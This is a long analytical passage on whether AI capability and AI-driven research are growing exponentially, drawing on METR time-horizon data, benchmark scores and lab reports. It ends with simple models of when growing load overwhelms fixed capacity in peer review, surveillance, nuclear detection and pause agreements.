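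The two organisations disagree less about the numbers than about how to present them. Anthropic's sentence covers only the speed-up that AI causes, while METR's main estimate includes every cause. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a 1.9-fold pace, it contributes a factor of about 1.7, still below 2. The August report also described models from July, while METR looked at the company's progress up to October. The wording matters because safety commitments can depend on such a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

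None of this shows that r is above 1. METR compares the slope before October 2025 with the slope after it, and two slopes aren't enough to tell whether the growth rate is still rising. A company that got a one-time boost from coding agents, after which β stayed at its new level, would produce the same two slopes as a company at the start of an explosion, where β would keep rising.

Li and colleagues calculate how long an observer in their model would need to tell steady growth from an explosion, with a 5 percent chance of error. If progress comes in steps of 1 percent, the observer needs about 6.6 months of data, which leaves around 10 months before the explosion. If it comes in doublings, the observer needs about 17 months, which leaves between 0.9 and 2.8 months. These estimates are optimistic because the observer sees every improvement as it happens and knows the original rate. Real observers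 rely on benchmarks, and METR concludes in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

### A steady rate at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the company had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, and its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

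A few weeks later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to take a different view. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

The two statements can both be true. Ideas get harder to find, so even a constant rate of progress requires more research effort every year. If AI supplied much of the extra effort, it would be a major factor in the gains without raising the growth rate. OpenAI's figures on how many research tasks its agents complete likewise show that AI is doing more of the work, but not whether progress has sped up. It is also possible that Google DeepMind's growth rate rose after October, or that Argon's score was the start of a new trend. The October report is stronger evidence than the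 interview because it uses a measured index, but a company's own index is hard for outsiders to check.

Anthropic's progress has therefore probably accelerated, but the evidence for the industry as a whole is mixed. Two measurements would help show whether a feedback loop is responsible. Companies could publish their rate of improvement every few months on a fixed scale, which would show whether β is still rising. They could also report their generation times, as Ord suggests, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. If each new model takes as long to build as the last, the loop can still speed up progress through larger gains each time, but it can't produce a blow-up.

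## Measured capability in different domains

The most cited evidence that capability itself grows exponentially is METR's chart of time horizons, which is based mostly on software tasks. Tests of other abilities give different levels, different growth rates or, in some cases, no growth rate at all. Some of these differences are real, and others come from how the tests score ability.

### How METR measures a time horizon

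METR hires people with about five years of relevant experience on average and times them on self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. An AI agent tries each task six times, and a program scores the results. METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's chance of success at each task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

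METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

An AI with a two-hour horizon consistently completes some two-hour tasks and consistently fails others, so it doesn't have an even chance on every one. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AIs. In 83 percent of cases, an AI's repeated runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed, while a statistical model with independent runs would predict about 60 percent. An AI's failures therefore depend more on the task than on luck.

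Time horizon estimates are weakest for the longest tasks. In the larger task set that METR (2026) announced in January, it had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. When an AI solves nearly every task in the set, its horizon, the task length at which its fitted success rate falls to 50 percent, lies beyond most of the data. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks.

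### From seven months to about four

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Since 2023 they have doubled faster, every 165 days on the original tasks and every 131 days (4.3 months) on the larger set. Measuring from 2023 instead of 2019 therefore raises β from 1.19 to 1.53 a year, and using the larger set of tasks raises it further to 1.93. More than half of the apparent acceleration came from testing AIs on a different mix of tasks.

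The newsletter Understanding AI lists METR's horizons for five well-known models, and the last column of the table gives the doubling time between each model and the one before it.

| Model | Release | Time horizon | Doubling time since the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 30 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 4 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
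| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

Growth in time horizons seems to accelerate steadily on a chart that begins with GPT-4, but much less clearly on one that includes GPT-3.5. The latest value is also very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Even if GPT-5's horizon were exactly three hours, the doubling time between the two models could be anywhere from 1.3 to 7.3 months.

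In January, Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Within two months, Opus 4.6 was halfway to her median. Starting from about five hours in November 2025, the seven-month doubling trend reaches 18 hours by the end of 2026, and the 131-day doubling trend reaches 42. Both are above 16 hours, so the tasks in use at the start of the year could not have been used to distinguish them.

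The growth rate is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, re-analysed METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, which for 131 days means a range of about 118 to 144 days. This range reflects choices in the analysis and isn't a confidence interval. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

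An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number changes C0 but not β, so the growth rate stays the same. An error that grows with task length is more serious because it changes β. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks, and they would finish those tasks faster than the people timed on the easy ones would. If the recorded times for the longest tasks are half of what a comparable person would need, the horizon has doubled about 8.5 times since GPT-4 instead of 7.5, and the doubling time is about 12 percent shorter than estimated from the recorded times.

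Other corrections would lower the latest horizons. One approach in METR's March note on its modelling assumptions (2026) suggests that noise in the task lengths has inflated the best models' horizons, and that correcting for it would cut them by about 30 percent, though the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 60 percent. Leaving out the 15 percent of tasks that are public lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40 percent.

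### Has growth already passed its turning point?

Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that the same data fit a levelling-off at least as well. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point, where the horizon gains the most minutes per month, fell on June 6, 2025. Kwa and colleagues had also fitted a logistic curve, but reported an inflection point far in the future.

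A logistic curve reaches half of its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection date and had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. If the curve passes close to that value, the value is more than half of the ceiling, so the ceiling is at most about four and a half hours.

Evidence against that ceiling came quickly. On December 19, 2025, METR added a horizon of almost five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Ge and colleagues' paper is dated seven weeks later, but its data end with a model released in November. Opus 4.6 later reached 12 hours, and even the lower end of its interval is above the ceiling. Without the public tasks, its horizon would still be about seven hours. The single logistic curve was therefore almost certainly wrong about the near future.

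Ge and colleagues' other model, in which separate advances multiply each other's effects, is harder to test. It has two components:

h(t) = γ1·B(t)·[1 + γ2·R(t)]

Here h is the time horizon, B is base capability, R is reasoning capability, and γ1 and γ2 set their weights. R applies only to models trained to reason. B and R are both logistic, with fitted inflection points on November 21, 2024, for B and June 6, 2026, for R. Once both dates have passed, progress levels off unless a new breakthrough adds another factor.

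Ge and colleagues also tried exponential curves for B and R. The mean squared error was 2,875, compared with 204 for the logistic version. This is only weak evidence for the plateau they use it to support. With γ2 at zero, the exponential version becomes an ordinary exponential, and METR's ordinary exponential had an error of only 340. A more flexible formula can't fit worse than a special case of itself if both are fitted to minimise the same error. But Ge and colleagues fitted their version to individual successes and failures, then compared the errors in minutes. The large gap comes from that mismatch and possibly from their statistical priors.

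The two-part model gives nearly the same forecasts as METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026, so most results from the first half of the year can't distinguish between them. If horizons doubled every seven months, a horizon of five hours in November 2025 would have reached about ten hours by early July. Opus 4.6 already had a horizon of 12 hours in February, so progress was probably ahead of both forecasts, though the interval around that estimate is too wide to be sure.

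Evidence from after July does not show a plateau. In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Using a different measure, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as before.

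METR responds to the general argument for a logistic curve on its page about time horizons, where it says the logistic fits poorly because it has seen no slowdown and because early data barely constrain the ceiling. Ge and colleagues dispute the lack of a slowdown, so the first reason persuades only someone who already accepts METR's fit. The second reason is stronger, since the four-and-a-half-hour ceiling, for example, was exceeded within months. In METR's own comparison of curves, exponential growth fit clearly better than linear or hyperbolic growth, but the comparison covered models released up to March 2025 and provides little evidence about the period since then.

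Ge and colleagues wanted to show that existing forecasts are fragile because they assume, often implicitly, that breakthroughs will keep arriving. They did not claim to make a rigorous forecast themselves, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. The results of 2026 don't refute their argument, but they give it little support, because anyone can explain continued growth afterwards by adding a third S-curve. The two-part model would become properly testable if its supporters said beforehand which advances would count as a new component.

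### Scores that can't exceed 100 percent

Most benchmarks report the share of questions a model answers correctly. Unlike a time horizon, this score cannot exceed 100 percent, so its growth must slow as it nears that limit. A score of 5 percent, for example, can double only four times.

FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, shows how quickly this can happen. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score rose from about 5 percent at the launch in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026. If the log-odds of a correct answer had risen at a constant rate over those 14 months, the score would have gone from 5 to 59 percent in the first seven months and to 97.6 percent in the next seven. At the same rate, another seven months would add only 2.3 points, and someone who looked only at the score would conclude that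 progress in mathematics had stopped.

Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions in many disciplines, has not reached that stage. The best score in the paper that introduced it was 8 percent (Phan et al., 2025). In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. Measured in log-odds, the monthly gain was about a third of that on FrontierMath Tier 4. The pace also depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty, so this doesn't show that AI improved three times as fast at mathematics. If all the questions in a test are about equally hard, a small gain in ability is enough to solve nearly all of them, while scores rise slowly on a test with a wide range of difficulty. Tool use also makes the two scores on Humanity's Last Exam hard to compare.

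The practical range of benchmark scores may not be 0 to 100 percent. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that errors in a benchmark can keep scores below 100 percent, and that random guessing gives 25 percent on multiple-choice questions with four options. If 10 percent of a test's official answers were wrong, a perfect model would score about 90 percent, and a model scoring 74 percent would already have 82 percent of the attainable score.

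The same problem undermines a well-documented argument for diminishing returns. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) reports that annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to $250 billion. It concludes that improvements were getting harder to obtain.

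A steady rate of improvement would also produce shrinking gains. If a model starts by getting 52 percent of questions wrong and its error rate falls by 31 percent every year, its score rises by 16.1 points in the first year and by 3.6 in the fifth. These are El Louadi's figures, and the gains shrink even though the proportional improvement stays the same. Spending grew about 48 percent a year over the same period. Each cut in errors therefore cost more than the last, which is a real form of diminishing returns, but the smaller gains in points are not additional evidence for it.

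El Louadi's other chart can't settle the question either, because he calculated what he calls the observed loss from the growth of training compute and a scaling law, not from measured losses. The line declines smoothly, with no sign of AI speeding up its own development, but a line calculated this way would be smooth even if the models' actual progress had accelerated.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by combining tests of different difficulty. To test whether progress has accelerated, Epoch AI built a mathematics index from results on FrontierMath and easier school-level competitions. Like the Epoch Capabilities Index, it puts all questions and AIs on one scale, so it can keep measuring progress as long as people can write harder questions.

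Langley estimated the curvature of six measures of AI capability and found that none was significantly accelerating and two were significantly slowing. If all six were growing exactly exponentially and were independent, two or more would appear to slow by chance only about 1 percent of the time under the usual 5 percent test. The slowdown is therefore probably more than noise, although the measures are unlikely to be fully independent if the same models took several of the tests. A slowdown on an unlimited scale would count against the exponential model, but scores with a ceiling are expected to slow regardless of what happens to ability.

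The lack of significant acceleration is weaker evidence, because curvature tests on short, noisy records easily miss moderate changes. Langley's results fit steady growth, but they don't rule out a recent acceleration such as the one METR found at Anthropic.

### Whether a doubled horizon is a doubled capability

O'Neill and colleagues treat the two as the same thing. They project a 5,000-fold gain over GPT-4 and a 200-fold gain over GPT-5 by 2030, which implies that GPT-5 was 25 times as capable as GPT-4. But they also cite a test of ten cognitive abilities on which GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, a ratio of 2.1. The paper's two measures of the same progress therefore differ by a factor of 12.

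The 25-fold figure compares the lengths of tasks that the models complete 80 percent of the time, and the twofold figure compares shares of a fixed test. Neither is the correct ratio. Lewis argues that phrases such as "ten times better" make sense only on a scale with a true zero. Celsius has no true zero, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A time horizon does have a true zero, but it is a zero of task length, and nobody has shown that an AI with half the horizon has half the ability.

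The change in success rates shows more clearly what a doubling of the horizon means in practice. Suppose each doubling raises the log-odds of success by 0.59, the slope implied by Fogelson and colleagues' illustration of two competing developers. If an old model completes a task half the time, a new model with twice the horizon completes it 64 percent of the time. If the old model succeeds 80 percent of the time, as in O'Neill and colleagues' projection, the new one succeeds 88 percent of the time. That improvement is useful, but few people who used both models would call the new one twice as capable.

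The doubling matters more to someone who hands over whole projects unchecked. Whether it saves twice as much human time still depends on how much of the work is in projects that long and how quickly a person can find out that the AI has failed.

Nguyen and Fithian plotted their estimates of each AI's ability directly, without converting them into minutes. After rescaling, the plot was almost identical to METR's chart, and closer to it than their own improved time horizons were. They suggest that METR may have been measuring ability all along and only labelling it in minutes. If so, the chart would still be a useful record of progress, but its vertical axis could not be used to say, for example, that one AI's result is twice another's.

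### Similar growth rates at very different levels

The assumption of a single β holds fairly well within programming. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's method to a separate benchmark of machine-learning problems and finds that horizons doubled every 4.8 months between June 2023 and February 2026 (95 percent interval 3.8 to 5.8). The horizons themselves are quite different on the two benchmarks. GPT-4 has a horizon of 24 minutes on the machine-learning problems and 4 minutes on METR's tasks, while Opus 4.6 has 38 hours on the machine-learning problems and 12 hours on METR's tasks.

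| Tasks | Period | Doubling time of the 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original tasks | 2019 to 2025 | 7 months |
| METR's original tasks | since 2023 | 5.4 months |
| METR's larger set of tasks | since 2023 | 4.3 months |
| WeirdML | June 2023 to February 2026 | 4.8 months (3.8 to 5.8) |
| Research tasks inside OpenAI | March to October 2026 | about 5 months, from two dates |

The differences since 2023 are small enough to be statistical noise, but they would still matter in a forecast. A horizon that doubles every 131 days grows about 330-fold in three years, compared with 35-fold for one that doubles every seven months. Nearly all of these tasks involve writing code, so the table tests whether β is the same across kinds of programming and provides little evidence about biology or persuasion.

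METR reports similar exponential trends in other domains, but with different absolute horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If two domains have the same β, a difference in horizon amounts to a constant delay. A domain whose horizon is 100 times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind, or about two and a half years at the recent rate. If its β is also lower, the delay grows over time.

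A time horizon means little in some domains. The method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work that found this relationship to be weak for video understanding and across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A video task can take a person an hour just because the video lasts an hour. An AI could answer easy questions about long videos and fail hard questions about short ones, and the fitted horizon would then be a poor measure of its ability.

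### Real work and judgment

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons are far shorter in real work than on tests. He estimated METR horizons for recent models from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and compared them with company data on AI use. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google.

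METR had warned of a gap like this. Its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, and its time estimates describe someone new to a project, such as a freelance contractor, who takes much longer than a colleague who knows the code. In METR's follow-up work, agents also did substantially worse when it judged their results as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Even so, a factor of 33 is much larger than most readers of the chart would guess. If both horizons doubled every 131 days, the horizon for real work at OpenAI would be about 22 months behind the one measured in the tests.

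Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If that continued, real work would have a lower β than the tests, which would be worse for the exponential model than a constant delay. But the period is only four months, and he extrapolated the test horizons from an index rather than measuring them. Based on OpenAI's figures for March and October, its 50 percent horizon seems to have doubled about every five months, close to the rate on METR's tasks. An 80 percent horizon can grow more slowly than a 50 percent one if agents begin to succeed at long tasks while still failing at some short ones.

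Epoch AI tested the newest models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A pass-or-fail standard can hide a lot of progress, since a model that falls just short fails along with a hopeless one. But the test does show that models at the top of a benchmark-based index can still fall short of what an employer would accept.

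Models are further behind on work that depends on judgment. Some of the new tasks in METR's November update resemble the less routine parts of AI research. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The likely reason, according to Newsroom America, is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can check each answer immediately, as in mathematics and coding. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm.

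A success rate of zero also makes it impossible to estimate β. A model that is far from producing a useful evaluation and one that will manage it next year both score zero. The early part of a logistic curve looks flat for a long time, as it would have for the hardest mathematics problems a few years ago. The results on judgment therefore show a large difference in level between domains, but give no reason to expect either rapid or slow growth.

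Even where answers are easy to check, models differ in what they are good at. Lee splits the Epoch Capabilities Index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable in software engineering, 164 to 167. When the overall lead passes from one company to another, a forecaster who tracks only the leading model starts measuring a different set of strengths, and might mistake that for a change in β.

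### Driving and factual reliability

In driving, AI can perform well on average and still fail in unusual situations. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's finding that, over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. They therefore drove about 5.6 times as far between such crashes. But in November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure.

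We can't get a growth rate from the injury rate, because it is a single comparison with people. To estimate β for driving, we would need the distance between failures for successive versions of the software on similar roads. Similar roads are hard to find because a company expands into harder places as its cars improve. If it moved onto freeways or into snow as its software got better, the distance between failures might stay flat while the cars' ability rose. Rare failures also take a long time to count. A car that fails once in ten million miles has to drive about a billion miles before its failure rate is known to within 20 percent.

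Factual reliability does not follow the ranking of general capability. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses instead of abstaining when it can't answer a question correctly. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), it ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, with a guessing rate of 59 percent. A few weeks earlier, the rate had been 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

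If two models could each answer 60 out of 100 questions from knowledge, one that guessed at Astra's rate on the rest would give about 24 wrong answers, and one that guessed at Argon's rate would give fewer than two. The difference depends on whether a model declines to answer when it lacks the knowledge, which developers can change in training without changing the model's knowledge. A company could cut wrong answers tenfold in one release and then make no further progress, or let them rise again in exchange for more correct guesses. A smooth curve with a constant β would describe either pattern poorly.

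## Collapse as a limit that capability crosses

O'Neill and colleagues call exponential growth ultimately unsustainable, but we can't predict what will fail or when from growth alone. A model of collapse also needs a limit, such as the number of submissions that reviewers can check, and a link between capability and the load on that limit. Given both, we can work out the date of the collapse with a short calculation.

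### How long until the limit

Suppose the load starts at W0 and grows in proportion to capability, so that it equals W0·e^(βt), while the limit stays fixed at M. The slack, s, is M/W0. The system fails when W0·e^(βt) = M. Dividing by W0 gives e^(βt) = s, and taking logarithms gives the crossing time

t* = ln(s)/β

With a slack of 16 and a load that doubles every six months (β = 1.386 a year), t* is 2.0 years, or four doublings.

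If protective capacity also grows, at rate h, the load has to catch up with a moving limit. The condition becomes e^(βt) = s·e^(ht), and so

t* = ln(s)/(β − h)

If h is at least β, the load never reaches the limit, however fast it grows.

If the limit is fixed, doubling the slack delays the crossing by one doubling time, ln 2/β. With a doubling time of six months, an institution that raises its slack from 2 to 4 gains six months, and so does one that raises it from 1,000 to 2,000. There is also little warning, because half of the capacity is still unused six months before the failure.

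For the same reason, a forecaster doesn't need to know a fixed limit precisely. If the true limit is ten times higher than assumed, the collapse comes only 1.7 years later. Errors in the growth rates matter much more when capacity grows almost as fast as capability. With a slack of 16, β at 1.386 and h at 1.25, the crossing takes 20 years. Raising β by 10 percent shortens this to 10 years, while lowering it by 10 percent prevents the crossing altogether.

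The load may also grow more slowly than capability. If it rises with the square root of capability, its growth rate is β/2 and the crossing takes twice as long. If it rises with the logarithm of capability, exponential growth in capability produces only linear growth in load.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, derives these results for yearly percentages. If load grows by a fraction g each year and capacity by a fraction h, then

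t* = ln(s)/[ln(1 + g) − ln(1 + h)]

and load overtakes capacity only if g is greater than h. It is the same formula, because yearly growth of g corresponds to a continuous rate of ln(1 + g).

Naito also proves that a load growing by a fixed percentage each year always overtakes capacity growing by a fixed amount each year. Suppose the load quadruples every year and the slack is 16. An institution that adds an amount equal to its original capacity every year reaches the limit after 3 years, when load and capacity are both 64 times the initial load. That is one year later than if it had added nothing.

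### The same limit under different curves

Each load in the table starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 1.386 a year. The numbers are years until the load reaches capacity.

| Growth of the load | Slack 16, fixed capacity | Slack 32, fixed capacity | Slack 16, capacity doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Linear | 10.8 | 22.4 | never |
| Logistic, ceiling 20 | 3.0 | never | never |
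| Logistic, ceiling 12 | never | never | never |
| Hyperbolic, exponent 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Any load that grows without a ceiling eventually crosses a fixed limit, even if it grows only linearly. The argument that collapse is inevitable under fixed capacity therefore requires only that growth not stop below the limit, whether or not it is exponential. Exponential growth mainly affects when the load crosses the limit, which in this example is almost nine years earlier than under linear growth.

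When capacity doubles every year, whether the load ever crosses it depends on the shape of the load's growth curve. The linear load eventually crosses a fixed limit, but it never catches up with capacity that doubles every year. The hyperbolic load would become infinite after 1.44 years, so it would exceed any finite capacity before then.

The benefit of extra slack also depends on the growth curve. Doubling the slack delays collapse by six months under exponential growth and by over 11 years under linear growth. Under logistic growth with a ceiling of 20, it prevents collapse permanently, because the limit is then above the ceiling.

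After one year the two logistic curves are at 3.7 and 3.5, too close to tell apart, but only one of them ever crosses the fixed limit of 16, about two years later.

### Reviewers and a growing pile of submissions

Naito applies the formula to human review in fields where anyone can submit, such as patent examination, court filings and academic peer review. The load is the number of submissions times the review time for each. If it grows 30 percent a year, doubling review capacity postpones the crossing by 2.6 years, and permanently removing 95 percent of the load postpones it by 11.4 years. Lowering the growth rate works better over long periods. If capacity is fixed, cutting the rate from 30 to 15 percent nearly doubles the time left before the crossing.

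The evidence that review loads grow exponentially is thin. Naito cites research on more than two million preprints, in which authors who adopted language models increased their output by 24 to 89 percent. Patent applications in Japan reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total. Both show that AI can raise the load quickly, but a one-time increase of 89 percent uses up less than one doubling of slack. Exponential growth would require authors to keep increasing their output by the same percentage, or new authors to keep arriving.

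Institutions can also limit what they accept. In 2026 the preprint server arXiv restricted each person to two submissions a month. A cap like this limits submissions per person, but the total can still rise as more people submit. Naito proposes a stronger measure that charges submitters for the review time they are likely to use, estimated from features such as the number of pages and patent claims. It also caps the total load. In simulations with assumed parameters, the measure postponed the crossing by a median of three years compared with improving supervision alone. In most simulations this advantage disappeared if the measure's effect wore off within about six years.

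*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) calls collapse a "mathematical inevitability" if the number of claims and the ease of imitating good research both grow exponentially while verification capacity stays the same. In the paper, collapse means that researchers stop putting any effort into being right, because effort spent on looking right brings greater rewards.

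They define verification pressure as

Λ = (claims per year × cost of verifying one claim) / verification capacity

When Λ is above 1, reviewers can check only a share 1/Λ of the claims, and they judge the rest by superficial signs such as benchmark scores. Let γ be the return on improving those signs when nobody checks, and f the return on the first bit of honest effort. Honest effort falls to zero when

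(1 − 1/Λ)·γ ≥ f

Solving for Λ turns this into a limit of the kind in the table:

Λ ≥ γ/(γ − f), if γ is greater than f

If imitation is twice as rewarding as honest effort, the limit is Λ = 2. A field that starts with Λ at 1/8 has a slack of 16, so it collapses after two years if claims double every six months, and after 10.8 years if they grow linearly from the same initial rate. Exponential growth again affects only the date of collapse. But if γ is no greater than f, no number of claims can produce the collapse, because honest effort is at least as rewarding even when nobody checks anything. The argument therefore depends heavily on AI making imitation more rewarding.

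You et al. also warn that a field can look healthy until it collapses. In the example with Λ = 2, if the errors in superficial judgments vary as much as the papers' true quality, their formula gives a correlation of 0.89 between review scores and true quality even when honest effort reaches zero.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that verification capacity stays the same. You et al. reject keeping it fixed as a policy and want AI to check evidence, for example by testing whether a paper's code matches its text. If AI expanded verification capacity as fast as it increased the number of claims, Λ would stay constant. This is most plausible in fields where a computer can determine whether a result is correct, as with formal mathematical proofs. Naito excludes such fields from his analysis.

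### Surveillance systems that collect too much

Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, compares several growth curves. A surveillance system records many attributes of each person, such as places visited and payments made, and raises an alert when at least m of them match a suspicious profile. An innocent person matches on each attribute with a small probability p. As the system collects more attributes, chance matches accumulate, and Pollanen dates the failure to when innocent people have m matches on average.

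In his example, a border system starts with 100 attributes, each matching 1 percent of innocent people, and raises an alert at five matches. The average innocent person has one match, so the slack is 5. If the number of attributes grows 50 percent a year, the average reaches five and the system fails after 4.0 years. Raising the alert level to 10 matches extends this to 5.7 years. With the alert level still at five, a system that added 50 attributes a year would last eight years. If the system could never collect more than 400 attributes, the average would level off at four and never reach the alert level.

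That last result shows how much the modeller's choice of limit matters. With an average of 4 chance matches, the system would still flag 37 percent of innocent people. At the calculated date of failure it would flag 56 percent, and on its first day it would already flag about 3,700 innocent people per million. The system is therefore already failing badly by the date the formula gives, so a curve that levels off just below the limit is not necessarily safe.

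*Science and the Future* (2013) gives an older example, a society in which the cost of safety grows until it exceeds the society's wealth. Net wealth rises for about 115 years and then plunges within about 15. The initial risk is one-hundredth of its eventual level. Starting at one-thousandth instead delays the plunge by only around twenty years.

### Hidden nuclear programmes

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, chose a logistic curve because material supplies and physics limit what even a very capable AI could help a state to build. They compare an index of the ability to hide a nuclear weapons programme with an index of the ability to detect one. In their baseline, the ability to hide a programme is

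120/(1 + 5·e^(−0.23t))

which starts at 20 and levels off at 120. Detection starts at 50 and improves in steps, to 55 after three years and 59 after seven, because governments have tended to upgrade it in response to crises. Setting the curve equal to 55 gives a crossing after 6.27 years. From then on, hiding has the advantage.

Allison and Herzog note that their equation becomes exponential if the ceiling is infinite. With the same growth coefficient of 0.23, the exponential would cross the limit after 4.4 years. It crosses sooner than the logistic partly because the logistic starts more slowly, at 19 percent a year instead of 23. An exponential with the same initial rate as the logistic would cross after 5.3 years.

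The exact ceiling hardly affects when capability crosses the limit, as long as the ceiling is far above it. Raising the ceiling from 120 to 140 makes the crossing about four months earlier. With a ceiling of 60, just above the final detection level, capability would take almost 21 years to cross the limit.

They repeat the calculation with faster growth, and with an ambitious programme that raises detection to 62 after one year, 72 after three and 82 after six. Their equations give these crossing times, if detection stays at its last level:

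| Doubling time that sets the growth coefficient | Crossing with ordinary upgrades | Crossing with the ambitious programme |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 6.3 years | 10.3 years |
| 25 months | 4.4 years | 7.2 years |
| 7 months | 1.1 years | 1.4 years |

Allison and Herzog treat the ambitious programme as enough to keep detection ahead of capability indefinitely at the slowest growth rate. Detection does stay ahead for their ten-year horizon, but the capability curve passes 82 four months after that horizon ends. Detection would have to rise above 120 to prevent the crossing permanently.

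The fastest rate they consider comes from the seven-month doubling of some AI capabilities. At that rate, the programme gains only four months, because most of its upgrades arrive after the crossing. They conclude that governments would then do better to restrict the technology or reduce states' reasons for wanting the bomb. This conclusion requires fast growth in the first two years and a ceiling well above what detectors can achieve, but not exponential growth, since their curve levels off.

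Allison and Herzog chose the starting values of 20 and 50 to reflect a consensus that detection is ahead, and they describe the index as a way to structure the analysis, so none of these dates is a forecast. If the ability to hide a programme started at 10 instead of 20, the baseline crossing would move from 6.3 to 10.3 years. Nobody has shown that a weapons programme becomes twice as easy to hide when AI can complete tasks that are twice as long.

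### An agreement that runs out of time

A limit can also be crossed while capability stays constant. In Gan's model of a pause agreement between two countries, a cheating country catches up faster the longer the pause has lasted, and the agreement fails when the other country no longer has enough time to respond.

The minimum response time depends on the payoffs from cheating and the cost of monitoring. In Gan's example, each country values cooperation at 2.5, a race at 1.0 and successful cheating at 3.2. A country whose cheating is caught in time ends up in a race. Cheating therefore has no advantage over cooperating once the chance of getting caught is at least 32 percent, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. A shorter response time requires more intensive monitoring to reach that 32 percent, and neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead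 of racing. At the assumed cost of monitoring, the shortest workable response time is 6.89 months.

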